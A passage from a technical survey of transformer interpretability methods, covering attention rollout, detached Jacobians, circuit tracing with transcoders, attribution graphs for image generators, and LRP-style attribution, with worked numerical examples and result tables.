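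Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, found that rollout looks much the same for different texts, with nearly all the weight on a few unimportant tokens, such as the marker at the start. They expanded the rollout product into its 2^N paths and grouped these by order, the number of attention layers the path passes through. The first-order term is an average of the individual layers' patterns, the second-order term is an average of products of two patterns, and so on.

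Rollout is uninformative partly because most paths pass through many attention layers. With 24 layers there are about 16.8 million paths, of which only 24 pass through a single attention layer and 94% pass through 8 to 16. Repeated mixing also moves weight towards the start of the text. Suppose the first token attends only to itself, and the second gives half its attention to the first and half to itself. After twelve such steps, the second position takes more than 99.9% of its weight from the first token.

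Liang and colleagues tested whether the low orders contain more information about the text. They trained an image classifier on attention maps from several language models to recognise which text each map came from, then tested it on maps from another model. For Qwen2-1.5B, the classifier was right 27.9% of the time with rollout, 52.6% with first-order maps and 76.5% with third-order maps. This shows that different models attend to a text in similar ways, but not that their attention maps explain their predictions.

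In the exact path expansion, a path through two heads contributes A₂A₁ ⊗ (M₁M₂)ᵀ, but rollout keeps only the attention patterns, A₂A₁. If two heads attend to the same token and one subtracts exactly what the other adds, their contributions from that token cancel, but rollout still counts both. Rollout also omits the feed-forward layers and normalisation, and treats every attention pattern as fixed.

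Even so, ranking tokens by attention gives moderately similar results to ranking them by the Jacobian. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared the two in Qwen2.5-0.5B on 85 documents. They scored each token by multiplying the attention it received from each head by the length of the vector that the head wrote from it, and summing over all heads and positions. They also estimated how strongly the logits respond to small changes in that token's vector. After they removed the effect of token position, the average rank correlation between the two measures was 0.635. It was 0.534 when they used attention weights alone, and close to zero when the two measures came from different documents.

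Maiorca and colleagues explain the agreement by considering a single attention layer with a frozen pattern, where the derivative is the sum of the heads' A_ij·Mᵀ blocks. The size of this sum reflects the sizes of the individual blocks if the heads don't systematically cancel. Cancellation was limited in four trained models, where the sum was at most 17% smaller than it would be if the heads' contributions were perpendicular to one another.

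Attention weights can correlate with a model's Jacobian without showing how that model computed its output. The Jacobians of Mamba and RWKV-4, language models without an attention mechanism, agreed with the attention weights of transformers about as well as a transformer's Jacobian did. Some words matter more than others for predicting what comes next, and any good model will respond to them. Maiorca and colleagues also prove that two sufficiently smooth models with nearly the same predictions must have similar Jacobians.

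### Explaining the pattern

A frozen map doesn't show how a head computed its attention weights, and the Jacobian may show very little about this either. If the weights in the earlier example were 0.001 and 0.999, the output would be 7.996, and raising the second score would change it at a rate of only 0.004. Elhage and colleagues point out the same problem in an induction head that attends confidently to one token. The gradient through the key is small, so it doesn't reveal the role of the preceding token, even though the head depends on that token to find the right position.

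We can avoid this by explaining the pre-softmax scores. A score is bilinear: it is linear in the query token's vector when the key token's vector is fixed, and vice versa. If the query token's vector is a sum of parts a₁, a₂, … and the key token's vector is a sum of parts b₁, b₂, …, the score is exactly the sum of a_k·B·b_lᵀ over all pairs of parts. In an induction head, a large share of the score should come from pairing the current token with what the previous-token head wrote at the attended position.

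*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) uses interactions between features, which are interpretable directions in a model's internal vectors, to explain why a head attends where it does. It adds these explanations to attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another and the model's output. Without them, the graphs could show only what moves through an attention pattern.

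Two other methods look for a small number of directions that affect a head's attention. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, search for low-dimensional signals that a model writes into tokens, causing a head to attend to those tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space in which queries and keys interact into low-rank components. In large language models, some of these components correspond to categories of meaning and others to binding, which links related items in a text.

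An attention score can be split exactly into contributions from pairs of features, but these do not give each pair's share of the attention weight, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. A pair that adds the same amount to every token's score has no effect on the attention pattern. Scores for different query tokens are also hard to compare, and Elhage and colleagues found no clearly right way to put them on a common scale.

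How much a pair of features affects an attention weight depends on what the other pairs contribute to the score. Suppose a head gives two tokens scores of 10 and 3, so the first token gets 99.9% of the attention weight. If two pairs of features each contribute 4 to the first token's score, removing either pair lowers the token's weight to 95%, but removing both lowers it to 27%.

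## One linear map for a whole transformer on one input

For a single input, freezing a transformer's attention patterns and normalisation denominators makes its attention and normalisation linear. The remaining nonlinear part is the activation function in the feed-forward layers. Recent language models mostly use smooth activation functions, but we can freeze these too. The whole model is then a linear map from that input's token vectors to the model's output.

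### Smooth activations

GELU multiplies a number x by Φ(x), the probability that a random draw from the standard normal distribution falls below x. Swish multiplies x by sigmoid(x). Both multipliers, called gates, are close to 0 for very negative x and close to 1 for large positive x. If we freeze the gate at its value for one input, the activation becomes multiplication by a constant.

At x = −0.75, GELU's gate is about 0.227 and its output is about −0.170. Its derivative is about 0.001, because the curve reaches its minimum very close to this point. Multiplying x by the derivative therefore gives almost zero, while multiplying x by the frozen gate gives the right output. The derivative is better for estimating how the output changes with x. If x falls to −1, the output rises slightly, to −0.159. Using the derivative gives almost no change, but using the frozen gate gives a fall to −0.227.

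As with attention, the Jacobian of any function f(x) = A(x)x is the frozen matrix A(x) plus a term for how A changes with x. For GELU at −0.75, the two terms are 0.227 and −0.226. For attention, Do and Thai call these terms "transport" and "gating", and show that the same split holds for layers with several heads, residual connections and normalisation.

Gated activations such as SwiGLU, which computes Swish(Wx) times Zx, need more care. Suppose W and Z are both 1 and x is 2, so the output is 1.76·2 = 3.52. If we freeze only the sigmoid, we are left with 0.88x². This has degree 2, so its derivative times x is 7.05, twice the true output. We have to freeze the whole factor Swish(Wx) and let x act only through Zx. (Freezing Zx and the sigmoid instead would give a different matrix with the same output.)

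### Assembling the matrices

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) applies these steps to complete language models. It is the journal version of *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*.

The method first runs the model on a prompt as usual. During this run, it marks the gates, the normalisation denominators and the attention weights as constants. The software library PyTorch has an operation for this, called "detach", which leaves a value unchanged but makes the library ignore it when computing derivatives. The method then differentiates the model's final vector, from which the model computes its logits, with respect to the vector of each input token. This gives one matrix per token, J⁺ᵢ, and the output is

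y = J⁺₀x₀ + J⁺₁x₁ + … + J⁺ₖxₖ,

where x₀ to xₖ are the vectors of the input tokens. Together, these matrices form the detached Jacobian. The sum has no constant term because the method uses models whose linear layers have no biases, as many openly available language models do.

A small example has two tokens, (3, −3) and (1, 1). RMSNorm divides the first by 3 and the second by 1. An attention head computes its weights from the normalised vectors. At the second position, it gives the first token a weight of 0.25 and the second 0.75. It doesn't otherwise change the normalised vectors, so its output is 0.25·(1, −1) + 0.75·(1, 1) = (1, 0.5). The residual connection adds the second token's original vector, giving (2, 1.5). A Swish unit takes the first entry, 2, as input and outputs 1.76.

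The first token's matrix is the product of the frozen factors along its path, 0.88·0.25·(1/3)·(1, 0) = (0.073, 0). The second token has two paths, one through the head and one along the residual connection, so its matrix is 0.88·(0.75 + 1)·(1, 0) = (1.54, 0). Multiplying each matrix by its token gives 0.22 and 1.54, which add up to 1.76.

The ordinary Jacobian instead gives 0 and 1.09, which add up to much less than the output. Lengthening the first token's vector has no effect on the output, because RMSNorm removes the extra length. Lengthening the second token's vector affects only the copy on the residual connection, and the slope of Swish at 2 is 1.09.

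### Accuracy and cost

Golden tested the method on models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, the largest being Qwen 3 14B. An appendix covers versions of DeepSeek R1, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2. At double precision, the detached Jacobian reproduced the output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. That bound is about 450 times machine epsilon (Golden gives 50). The ordinary Jacobian's reconstruction was far from the output.

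The small error is a good check on the software, since forgetting to freeze a single gate would have produced a large error. It isn't a finding about language models, because the algebra guarantees the match for any network whose layers all have the form A(x)x, including an untrained one.

For Llama 3.2 3B, each token's matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, so an eight-token prompt needs about 75 million entries. Computing them took around 10 seconds on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. The paper also reports 20 seconds for Qwen 3 14B at double precision on a 40 GB GPU, which is puzzling because the weights alone would take up about 112 GB.

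Longer prompts require an approximation. Golden used the Lanczos method, which relies on repeated multiplication instead of building the matrices, to compute the top 16 singular vectors per token for prompts of up to 100 tokens in Gemma 3 4B. An 80 GB GPU could handle just over 400 tokens when computing only the top singular vector for each, which is still short compared with the documents people give to language models.

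The method's main practical advantage is that it needs no training. Sparse autoencoders, which learn to describe a model's internal vectors using a few active features, need a compute-intensive training run for every model and layer.

### Reading the matrices

The singular vectors of each token's matrix can be translated into words by comparing input directions with the vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary and passing output directions through the model's output matrix. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". Golden found that the leading output directions corresponded to plausible next words, including "most" and "first". The input directions corresponded to variants of words in the prompt and to other words with no clear connection to it. The input and output directions nearly coincide in image denoisers but differ here, as we would expect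 of a model that predicts the next word from the previous ones.

The matrices also have very low stable ranks. Across 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. For later tokens, Qwen's matrices had higher stable ranks than Llama's. The paper concludes that a few singular vectors can approximate the entire computation.

A matrix's stable rank alone doesn't show whether its most amplified direction matters for a given prompt. That also depends on how much of the actual token vector lies along that direction. For example, the matrix with 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has a stable rank of (100 + 1)/100 = 1.01, so it amplifies one direction far more than the other. But at the input (0, 1) its output is (0, 1), which comes entirely from the weaker direction.

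Low rank may also come mostly from multiplying many matrices together, rather than from the structure of language. Saxe and colleagues found that products of many random matrices have very uneven singular values. A detached Jacobian also contains long matrix products, although residual connections weaken the effect. Comparing trained models with untrained ones would help show how much of the low rank comes from training.

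Golden also compared the words from Llama and Qwen for the 100 phrases. In 21 cases, the two models' strongest output directions gave similar lists of common continuations, such as "the" and "a" after "To see". In 38 cases, Qwen's weaker directions included words in other languages related to the phrase, such as the Chinese words for "vase" and "window" after "The broken". Qwen's lists contained fragments of words in 33 cases, and Llama's were more abstract in 14. These categories overlap, since they add up to 106, and they depend on someone's interpretation of short word lists. Still, the results suggest that the directions contain more than the single most likely next word.

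### Following a prediction through the layers

The same calculation works for the output of any intermediate layer, so we can watch a prediction develop. For the bridge prompt, Qwen 3 14B predicted "only". In its early layers, the words from the leading output directions were unintelligible. By layer 25, they included "bridge", "exit" and "highway". For the first input token, the top word was "largest" at layer 25 and "only" at layer 33. Some of the other words, such as "Saddam", "Elvis" and "Saskatchewan", are harder to explain.

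Early layers may be more intelligible than they look, because the model's output matrix is trained to decode the final layer, and an earlier layer might represent the same word along a different direction.

In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, the two leading output directions began at layer 11 to turn towards those of the final layer. The stable rank of the map from the input to each layer fell steadily with depth, while the stable rank of each layer's own map had a large peak near the end of the network. So the later layers apply fairly varied transformations, but the map from the original tokens has already narrowed to fewer directions by then.

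Golden also tried using the matrices to change what a model writes. The experiment computed a detached Jacobian up to a middle layer L for "The Golden Gate", a phrase that leads the models to predict "Bridge". It then applied these matrices to the tokens of an unrelated prompt and mixed the result with the model's normal vector at that layer:

λ·f_L(x_new) + (1 − λ)·J⁺_L(x_steer)·x_new.

Here f_L is the model's normal output at layer L, and λ sets how much of it to keep. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". When prompted about a trip to Arizona, Llama 3.1 8B described a Golden Gate Bridge trail in the Grand Canyon. Gemma 3 12B's output mentioned a nonexistent Broadway show named after the bridge.

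The paper takes these results as evidence that the matrices capture real semantic representations, but the results come from a pilot with one example per model. They also have a simpler explanation. A matrix with a stable rank close to 1 sends almost every input to a multiple of the same output vector, so multiplying a new prompt by it has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed "Golden Gate Bridge" vector, an established way of steering a model. A comparison with that method would show whether the rest of the matrix contributes anything.

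### Exact at a single point

As Golden notes, the map is only pointwise linear. In the two-token example, doubling the first token's vector to (6, −6) leaves the output at 1.76, because RMSNorm divides the vector by 6 instead of 3. Applying the matrices computed for the original input to the doubled vector gives 1.98.

According to the paper, the detached Jacobian is "extremely different" even a short distance away. This seems too strong as a general statement, since all the frozen factors change smoothly and a small enough step changes them only slightly. But unlike a ReLU network's map, the frozen map has no region in which it stays exact. For a small change h to the input x, its error grows in proportion to the size of h, because the map has the right value at x but the wrong slope. The tangent approximation f(x) + J(x)h has the right value and slope, so its error shrinks with the square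 of the size of h. But it has a constant term, f(x) − J(x)x, which we can't divide among the tokens.

Golden argues that nearby inputs matter less for language models, because real prompts contain only tokens from a fixed vocabulary and never the points between them. This is a fair defence if we only want to describe one prompt, but people usually want to use an explanation to predict what would happen if the prompt were different, for example if "bridge" were "road". Replacing a word moves the input a long way and usually changes the attention weights, gates and denominators, which the frozen matrices can't account for.

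The proposed solution is to compute the detached Jacobian for many predictions and look for patterns across them. Bell and colleagues recovered the true effects for their simulated genes by averaging many local matrices, but this approach has only been suggested for language models.

### Replacing feed-forward layers with features

A detached Jacobian divides the output among the input tokens, but it doesn't divide the computation in between into steps a person could follow. Circuit tracing tries to find such steps by combining frozen attention and normalisation with learned features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

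The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, a wide network that imitates the model's feed-forward layers. Each unit, or feature, reads the residual stream at one layer, and its activation is zero unless the value it computes exceeds a threshold. An active feature contributes to the imitated feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises the squared difference between the real and imitated outputs, plus a penalty for having many active features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token and a normalised error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had about 235 active per token and a normalised error of 21.7%.

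Replacing the feed-forward layers with the transcoder gives a new model that runs on any text. For the 18-layer model, the new model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest predictions, where the original gave the correct token a probability of 80% or more. This agreement is impressive for such a large substitution, but it isn't enough to explain the original model's individual predictions.

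For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this model keeps the attention patterns and normalisation statistics from the original model's run on the prompt, and adds a correction for the transcoder's error at each layer. All its internal vectors and outputs then match the original's exactly.

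The corrections are constants, so the local replacement model matches the original exactly only as long as nothing changes. Suppose a feed-forward layer outputs 5 and the features give 4.6, so the correction is 0.4. If we then change something earlier in the model so that the real layer would output 7 and the features would give 6, the local replacement model gives 6.4 instead of 7.

The payoff is that every direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The effect of a source feature s on a later feature t is

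a_s · Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}ᵀ J e_t,

where a_s is the activation of s, d_{s,ℓ} is the vector that s adds at layer ℓ, and e_t is the vector that t uses to read the residual stream. The sum runs over the layers from s up to the one before t. J is the Jacobian from layer ℓ to t with the attention patterns, the denominators and the feed-forward outputs all frozen. It equals a sum over all the paths through attention heads and residual connections, like the path expansions of linear residual networks. Golden's method keeps a linear path through each feed-forward layer, whereas here the features carry that influence instead.

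The effects on t from features, input tokens and error corrections add up to the value that is compared with t's threshold. An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential ones. Their usual settings keep about a tenth of the features and other nodes, and lose about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

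For the sum 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. One group of features responds to 6 and 9 as the last digits and promotes answers that end in 5. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the 6 in the original model, it answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the approximate size and added 9 to 9. Reversing the sign of the features for the 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the same way would have given 92.

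Some of these connections don't depend on the prompt. If two features interact only through the residual stream, the strength of their connection is the dot product of the vector one feature writes and the vector the other reads. These strengths form a fixed linear map between features, but much of it is misleading. Even among the largest positive connections, a significant proportion link features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text, so these connections probably never affect the model. Attention also contributes to the connections between features, and its contribution changes with every prompt.

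### How much of the graph is explained

The error corrections make the local replacement model exact however poor the transcoder is. They enter the graph as nodes with no inputs, so any influence that comes from them is unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced through features back to the input tokens. The completeness score is more lenient and gives credit for each node whose own inputs are mostly features or tokens. For one prompt, a cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. Using a separate transcoder for each layer lowered the replacement score to 0.37 but the completeness score only to 0.78.

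*CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library for the method, reports scores of about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Training a transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for the Llama model took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) ran 20 trials, each of which altered a single fact in a model's weights and then applied the unchanged transcoder. On prompts about the altered fact, the replacement score fell by about 0.3, but the completeness score fell by only about 0.06. Neither changed much on prompts about related, unaltered facts. According to the paper, the error corrections supply whatever the transcoder can no longer represent. The local replacement model would still match the edited model's output exactly, so that match doesn't measure how much the features explain.

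In one extreme case, Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled capital letters to ask Haiku for malicious software, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were corrections (error nodes), so the graph could not show why Haiku refused.

Frozen attention can also hide the main step of a computation. When Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the "B" back to the same letter in the list of options. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year, because that step affected the answer through the attention pattern.

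A graph also normally leaves out inactive features. Haiku has features that make it say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. On a question about a famous person, the suppressed features have zero activation, so they don't appear in the graph, although their inactivity is part of the reason the model answers. Researchers can add such features to a graph, but they first have to suspect which ones matter.

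### Checking with perturbations

A local replacement model matches the original model exactly by construction, so the main test is whether it predicts the effects of changes to the original. Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the activations of later features changed in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. A feature's influence in the graph also predicted its effect on the model's predictions better than its activation or its direct connection to the output did.

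These tests are partly circular. The researchers froze the original model's attention patterns during them, so the direct effect of one feature on another is, in their words, "nearly forced" to agree with the graph. The tests are informative about whether the indirect effects agree, for example when switching off one feature weakens a second, which then weakens a third. The attention patterns were frozen in both models, so the tests also can't detect errors caused by freezing them.

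A broader test made the same change in both models and compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If that error is relative to the squared size of the true change, a cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. In that case, most of the error comes from the direction of the change and very little from its size.

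The disagreement grows quickly in later layers. The predicted direction gets gradually worse, but the predicted size can become completely wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the cause is the frozen denominators, which can't rescale a vector that has grown too large. They conclude that their graphs may describe mechanisms correctly at a coarse level, but that predictions are much less reliable many layers ahead than a few layers ahead.

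They also often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero didn't change the output enough. This could happen if the graph captures only part of a mechanism and other parts of the model continue to do the same job.

A transcoder may also reproduce the model's outputs through different steps from the model's own. When each layer had a separate transcoder, the graph for a question about which country Copenhagen is in contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features that reinforced one another. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but if the original model strengthens the signal step by step, the graph doesn't show this.

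### Image generators

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) extended circuit tracing to diffusion transformers, which generate images from a written prompt. They mainly studied FLUX.1 [schnell] with four denoising steps. Its early blocks process text and image tokens with separate weights, and the two kinds exchange information only through attention.

Each text and image feed-forward layer in the first 16 blocks has its own transcoder. The transcoders also receive the current denoising step as input, because the vectors entering these layers change as the noise disappears. Without it, the text transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. The rest of the construction follows the one for language models, so the contributions to a chosen feature, plus a constant, add up exactly to its value before the ReLU.

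Each graph explains one feature at one position and one step, not a whole image. Building it takes up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on an H100 GPU. After pruning, other features accounted for 84% of the total for text features but only 46% for image features. For image features, errors made up another 30%, the original inputs made up 12%, and pruning removed most of the rest.

Across 20 image features, the share of influence from text fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. If the graphs are right, changing text features should work only early on. When Mazur and colleagues suppressed the text features for "cat" during the first two steps, the cat disappeared from 72.2% of the images. It never disappeared when they suppressed those features during the last two steps. Earlier research found that these models rely on the text mainly at the start, so this result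 is a good check of the method but not a new finding about the models.

They also used the graphs to correct mistakes. When asked for a white stop sign, the model often draws a red one. In the graph for its "red" feature, text features that associate the object with red made positive contributions, which often outweighed the negative contributions from the requested colour. The researchers tested corrections on eight prompts like this one, with 30 images each. An annotator judged every image without knowing which correction had produced it.

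| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| The "red" feature alone | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| With three often active at the same time as it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| With three chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The last two rows do not differ statistically significantly in colour, so the graph's main advantage was that it damaged fewer objects. It still failed on a blue strawberry, where suppressing the associations with red destroyed the strawberry in all 30 images.

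These corrections multiplied the features' activations by −80, far outside the range where we could expect a frozen linear map to be accurate. Their success supports the graph's choice of features but doesn't test the sizes of the contributions the graph assigns to them.

A similar experiment on two other image generators used a vision-language model to judge the images. Where the unmodified model had drawn the usual colour, the features from the graph produced the requested colour in 81.9% of images from FLUX.1 [dev], compared with 62.7% for the features that were often active together. With SD3.5-medium the figures were 65.7% and 41.4%, but even the features from the graph destroyed the object in a third of the images.

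## Why exact reconstruction does not single out an explanation

A detached Jacobian reproduces a language model's output almost to the limit of the computer's precision, but a matrix can do this without describing the model at all. Let f be any function and x any input other than zero. The matrix

M = f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖²

gives Mx = f(x), because xᵀx = ‖x‖². This works equally well if f is a transformer or a table of random numbers.

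Every row of M is a multiple of xᵀ, so M has rank one unless the output is zero. Its stable rank is exactly 1, slightly below the averages that Golden found for the first token in two language models. For a prompt with several tokens, we can stack the token vectors into one long x, and M then splits into one rank-one matrix per token. Translating the input and output directions of these matrices into words would even give sensible results. The input directions are the token vectors, so they would give the words of the prompt. The output direction is the model's output, so it would give the model's top predictions.

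Exactness, low rank and sensible words are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of an explanation. Findings that M could not produce are better evidence. One example is the related foreign words in Qwen's weaker directions, since M has no weaker directions.

If a matrix N satisfies Nx = 0, then M + N also reconstructs the output exactly. For an eight-token prompt in Llama 3.2 3B, exact reconstruction puts only one condition on the 24,576 entries in each row. Choosing the simplest matrix doesn't help, because M already has the lowest possible rank and the smallest sum of squared entries of all exact matrices.

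### Several matrices for one product

Even if we build the matrix by freezing parts of the computation, we can get different matrices that reproduce the same output. For example, f = x₁x₂ outputs 6 at (2, 3). Freezing x₂ gives the matrix (3, 0), freezing x₁ gives (0, 2), and averaging the two gives (1.5, 1). All three give 6 when applied to the input. The table compares them with the gradient, (3, 2).

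| Matrix | Shares of x₁ and x₂ | Result at (2, 3) | Result at (3, 3) | Result at (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 6 and 0 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| (0, 2) | 0 and 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| (1.5, 1) | 3 and 3 | 6 | 7.5 | 7 |
| Gradient, (3, 2) | 6 and 6 | 12 | 15 | 14 |
| True output | | 6 | 9 | 8 |

The first three matrices all reproduce the output exactly at (2, 3), but they divide it differently between the two inputs. Each of the first two correctly predicts the effect of changing one input but misses the effect of changing the other. Applied to (2, 3), the gradient gives twice the output, as Euler's theorem requires for a homogeneous function of degree 2, but it correctly predicts both effects, a rise of 3 in one case and 2 in the other.

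The gradient's shares also match the effects of removing each input. Setting either input to zero lowers the output from 6 to 0, an effect of 6. No exact matrix can match both effects, because its shares must add up to 6 and the effects add up to 12.

SwiGLU, which computes Swish(Wx) times Zx, contains the same kind of product. Suppose that for one unit Wx is x₁ and Zx is x₂. At x = (2, 3) the output is 1.76·3 = 5.28. If we freeze the Swish factor, the matrix is (0, 1.76), which attributes the whole output to x₂. If we freeze Zx and the sigmoid inside Swish, the matrix is (2.64, 0), which attributes it all to x₁. In a layer of n such units, there are 2ⁿ ways to make this choice, and any average of the resulting matrices also reproduces the output exactly.

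### Why a ReLU region has only one map

The affine map of a ReLU network is unique because it must also hold for neighbouring inputs. At (2, 1), the toy network and the rank-one matrix 4·(2, 1)/5 = (1.6, 0.8) both output 4. If x₁ rises to 2.1, the network outputs 4.3 but the matrix outputs 4.16.

If two affine maps with matrices M and M′ agree at x and at every nearby point x + h, then (M − M′)h = 0 for every small h. Therefore M = M′, and the biases are equal too.

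A smooth network has no linear regions. Only one affine map, the tangent, matches its value and slope at an input x, but for a transformer we generally can't divide the tangent's constant term among the inputs. If we instead freeze parts of the network at their values for x, we can give each input a share of the output. These shares add up to the output, but they depend on which parts we freeze.

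### Letting the architecture choose

The best defence of the detached Jacobian is that its frozen factors are quantities the model uses in its computation. An attention head multiplies value vectors by attention weights, and a normalisation layer divides by one number. A matrix built from these factors and the model's weights therefore follows the steps of the computation, unlike the rank-one matrix.

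This rules out most exact matrices, but not all. In SwiGLU, only one factor passes through Swish, which is a reason to treat it as a gate, but both factors carry information about the input. We can compare the remaining matrices by testing how well each predicts the effects of changing the input.

Researchers made these choices before anyone applied them to complete language models. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced in 2015, passes a network's output backwards through the layers, dividing it among the units that contributed. Its central requirement is conservation, meaning that each layer passes on exactly the total it receives. In a linear layer, each input's share is proportional to its contribution.

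Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) showed in *XAI for Transformers* where the simpler method of multiplying each input by its gradient breaks conservation in a transformer. In LayerNorm, the total attribution falls almost to zero, as follows from Euler's theorem. In an attention head, the total changes by an amount that depends on twice the covariance between the attention scores and the token vectors. The factor of two appears because each score is a product of two token vectors, so doubling every vector quadruples the scores.

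They solved this by treating the attention weights and the LayerNorm denominator as constants, using the same "detach" operation that Golden later used. They tested the method on text, images and molecules, and report that it outperformed existing methods on most tasks. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the activation functions of the feed-forward layers. The standard LRP rule for an activation function passes its whole share back to its input. This is equivalent to multiplying by the ratio of output to input, which for GELU or Swish is the frozen gate.

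### Which choice predicts removals

AttnLRP, a 2024 method, passes credit back through the attention weights instead of freezing them. When an attention head multiplies weights by values, AttnLRP gives half of the credit to each. It then passes the weights' half back through a linear approximation of the softmax and splits it equally between queries and keys.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result of equal splitting depends on the order of multiplication. For example, x₁x₂x₃ equals 24 at (2, 3, 4). If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, then x₃ gets 12 and the other two inputs get 6 each. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), then x₁ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. Dividing the shares by the inputs gives the matrices (3, 2, 3) and (6, 2, 1.5), and both reproduce the output exactly. The function is the same in both cases, and removing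 any one input lowers the output by 24.

Linear attention allows the same test on a trained network, because (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) are equal without the softmax. You et al. trained a small network of this kind on handwritten digits and computed AttnLRP's shares for both orders. The two sets of shares had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with the effects of removing single pixels. Integrated Gradients gave identical shares for both orders, but their correlation with the removal effects was −0.37, so a method can give the same result for every form of a function and still be inaccurate.

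They then compared the methods on BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to classify film reviews from two datasets, SST and IMDB. In one test, they measured the correlation between each token's share and the change in the output when they removed only that token. In the other, they removed tokens one after another, starting with the least important in one run and the most important in another, and compared the results. A larger difference between the two runs means a better ranking.

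| Method | Single removals, SST | Single removals, IMDB | Removal in order, SST | Removal in order, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen attention weights | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| True single-removal effects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Freezing the attention weights predicted the effects of removing single tokens on SST much better than AttnLRP did, but the two were almost equal on IMDB, and AttnLRP was slightly ahead on SST when tokens were removed in order. As the last row shows, even the true effects of single removals give a worse ranking for removing many tokens than either method does, because tokens interact. So the best choice of what to freeze depends on the change we want to predict.

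The best choice can also vary by layer. Freezing the weights helped most in BERT's middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rule could do better in early ones. You et al. suggest that the softmax approximation is at fault, because small changes to the scores are a poor guide to the large change that removing a token causes. However, they tested only one full transformer, and masking tokens produces texts unlike those it was trained on.

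Researchers now also use these rules to study whole datasets. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) multiplies each input of a forecasting model by a modified gradient of this kind, then averages the size of the result over many samples to estimate how much each variable matters.

### One matrix for an image classifier

*OMENN* (Wróbel, Janusz and colleagues, 2024) builds a single exact matrix for image classifiers, including vision transformers. Its method detaches every factor that multiplies the input, as Golden's does, but it also divides the biases among the pixels. It does this by adding a channel of ones to the image and treating each bias as a weight on that channel. The result is a map with one number per pixel, and these numbers add up to the classifier's score for one class.

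How the output is divided among the inputs is partly a matter of convention. A convolution adds its bias once for the whole patch under its kernel, and OMENN spreads that bias evenly over the patch. OMENN's formula for normalisation also treats the mean as a constant, whereas Ali and colleagues keep the subtraction of the mean in the matrix. If LayerNorm receives (1, 3), the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the first output is −1. If we treat only the standard deviation as constant, the inputs contribute 0.5 and −1.5 to that output. If we treat both statistics as constant, the inputs contribute 1 and 0, and the bias contributes −2.

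Wróbel and colleagues argue that their matrix is more accurate than the gradient, citing GELU at −0.75, where only the frozen gate reproduces the output. But the gradient better predicts how the output responds to small input changes there, so the example shows only that the two are useful for different purposes.

The OMENN paper tests the method on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures assembled from known parts, such as beaks and tails. Researchers can remove one part at a time to check whether an explanation highlights the parts that affect the prediction. The overall score averages three measures: whether the explanation finds all the important parts, ranks them correctly, and distinguishes between classes.

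| Method | Vision transformer | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMENN | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Chefer LRP (an LRP variant for transformers) | 0.86 | not tested | not tested |
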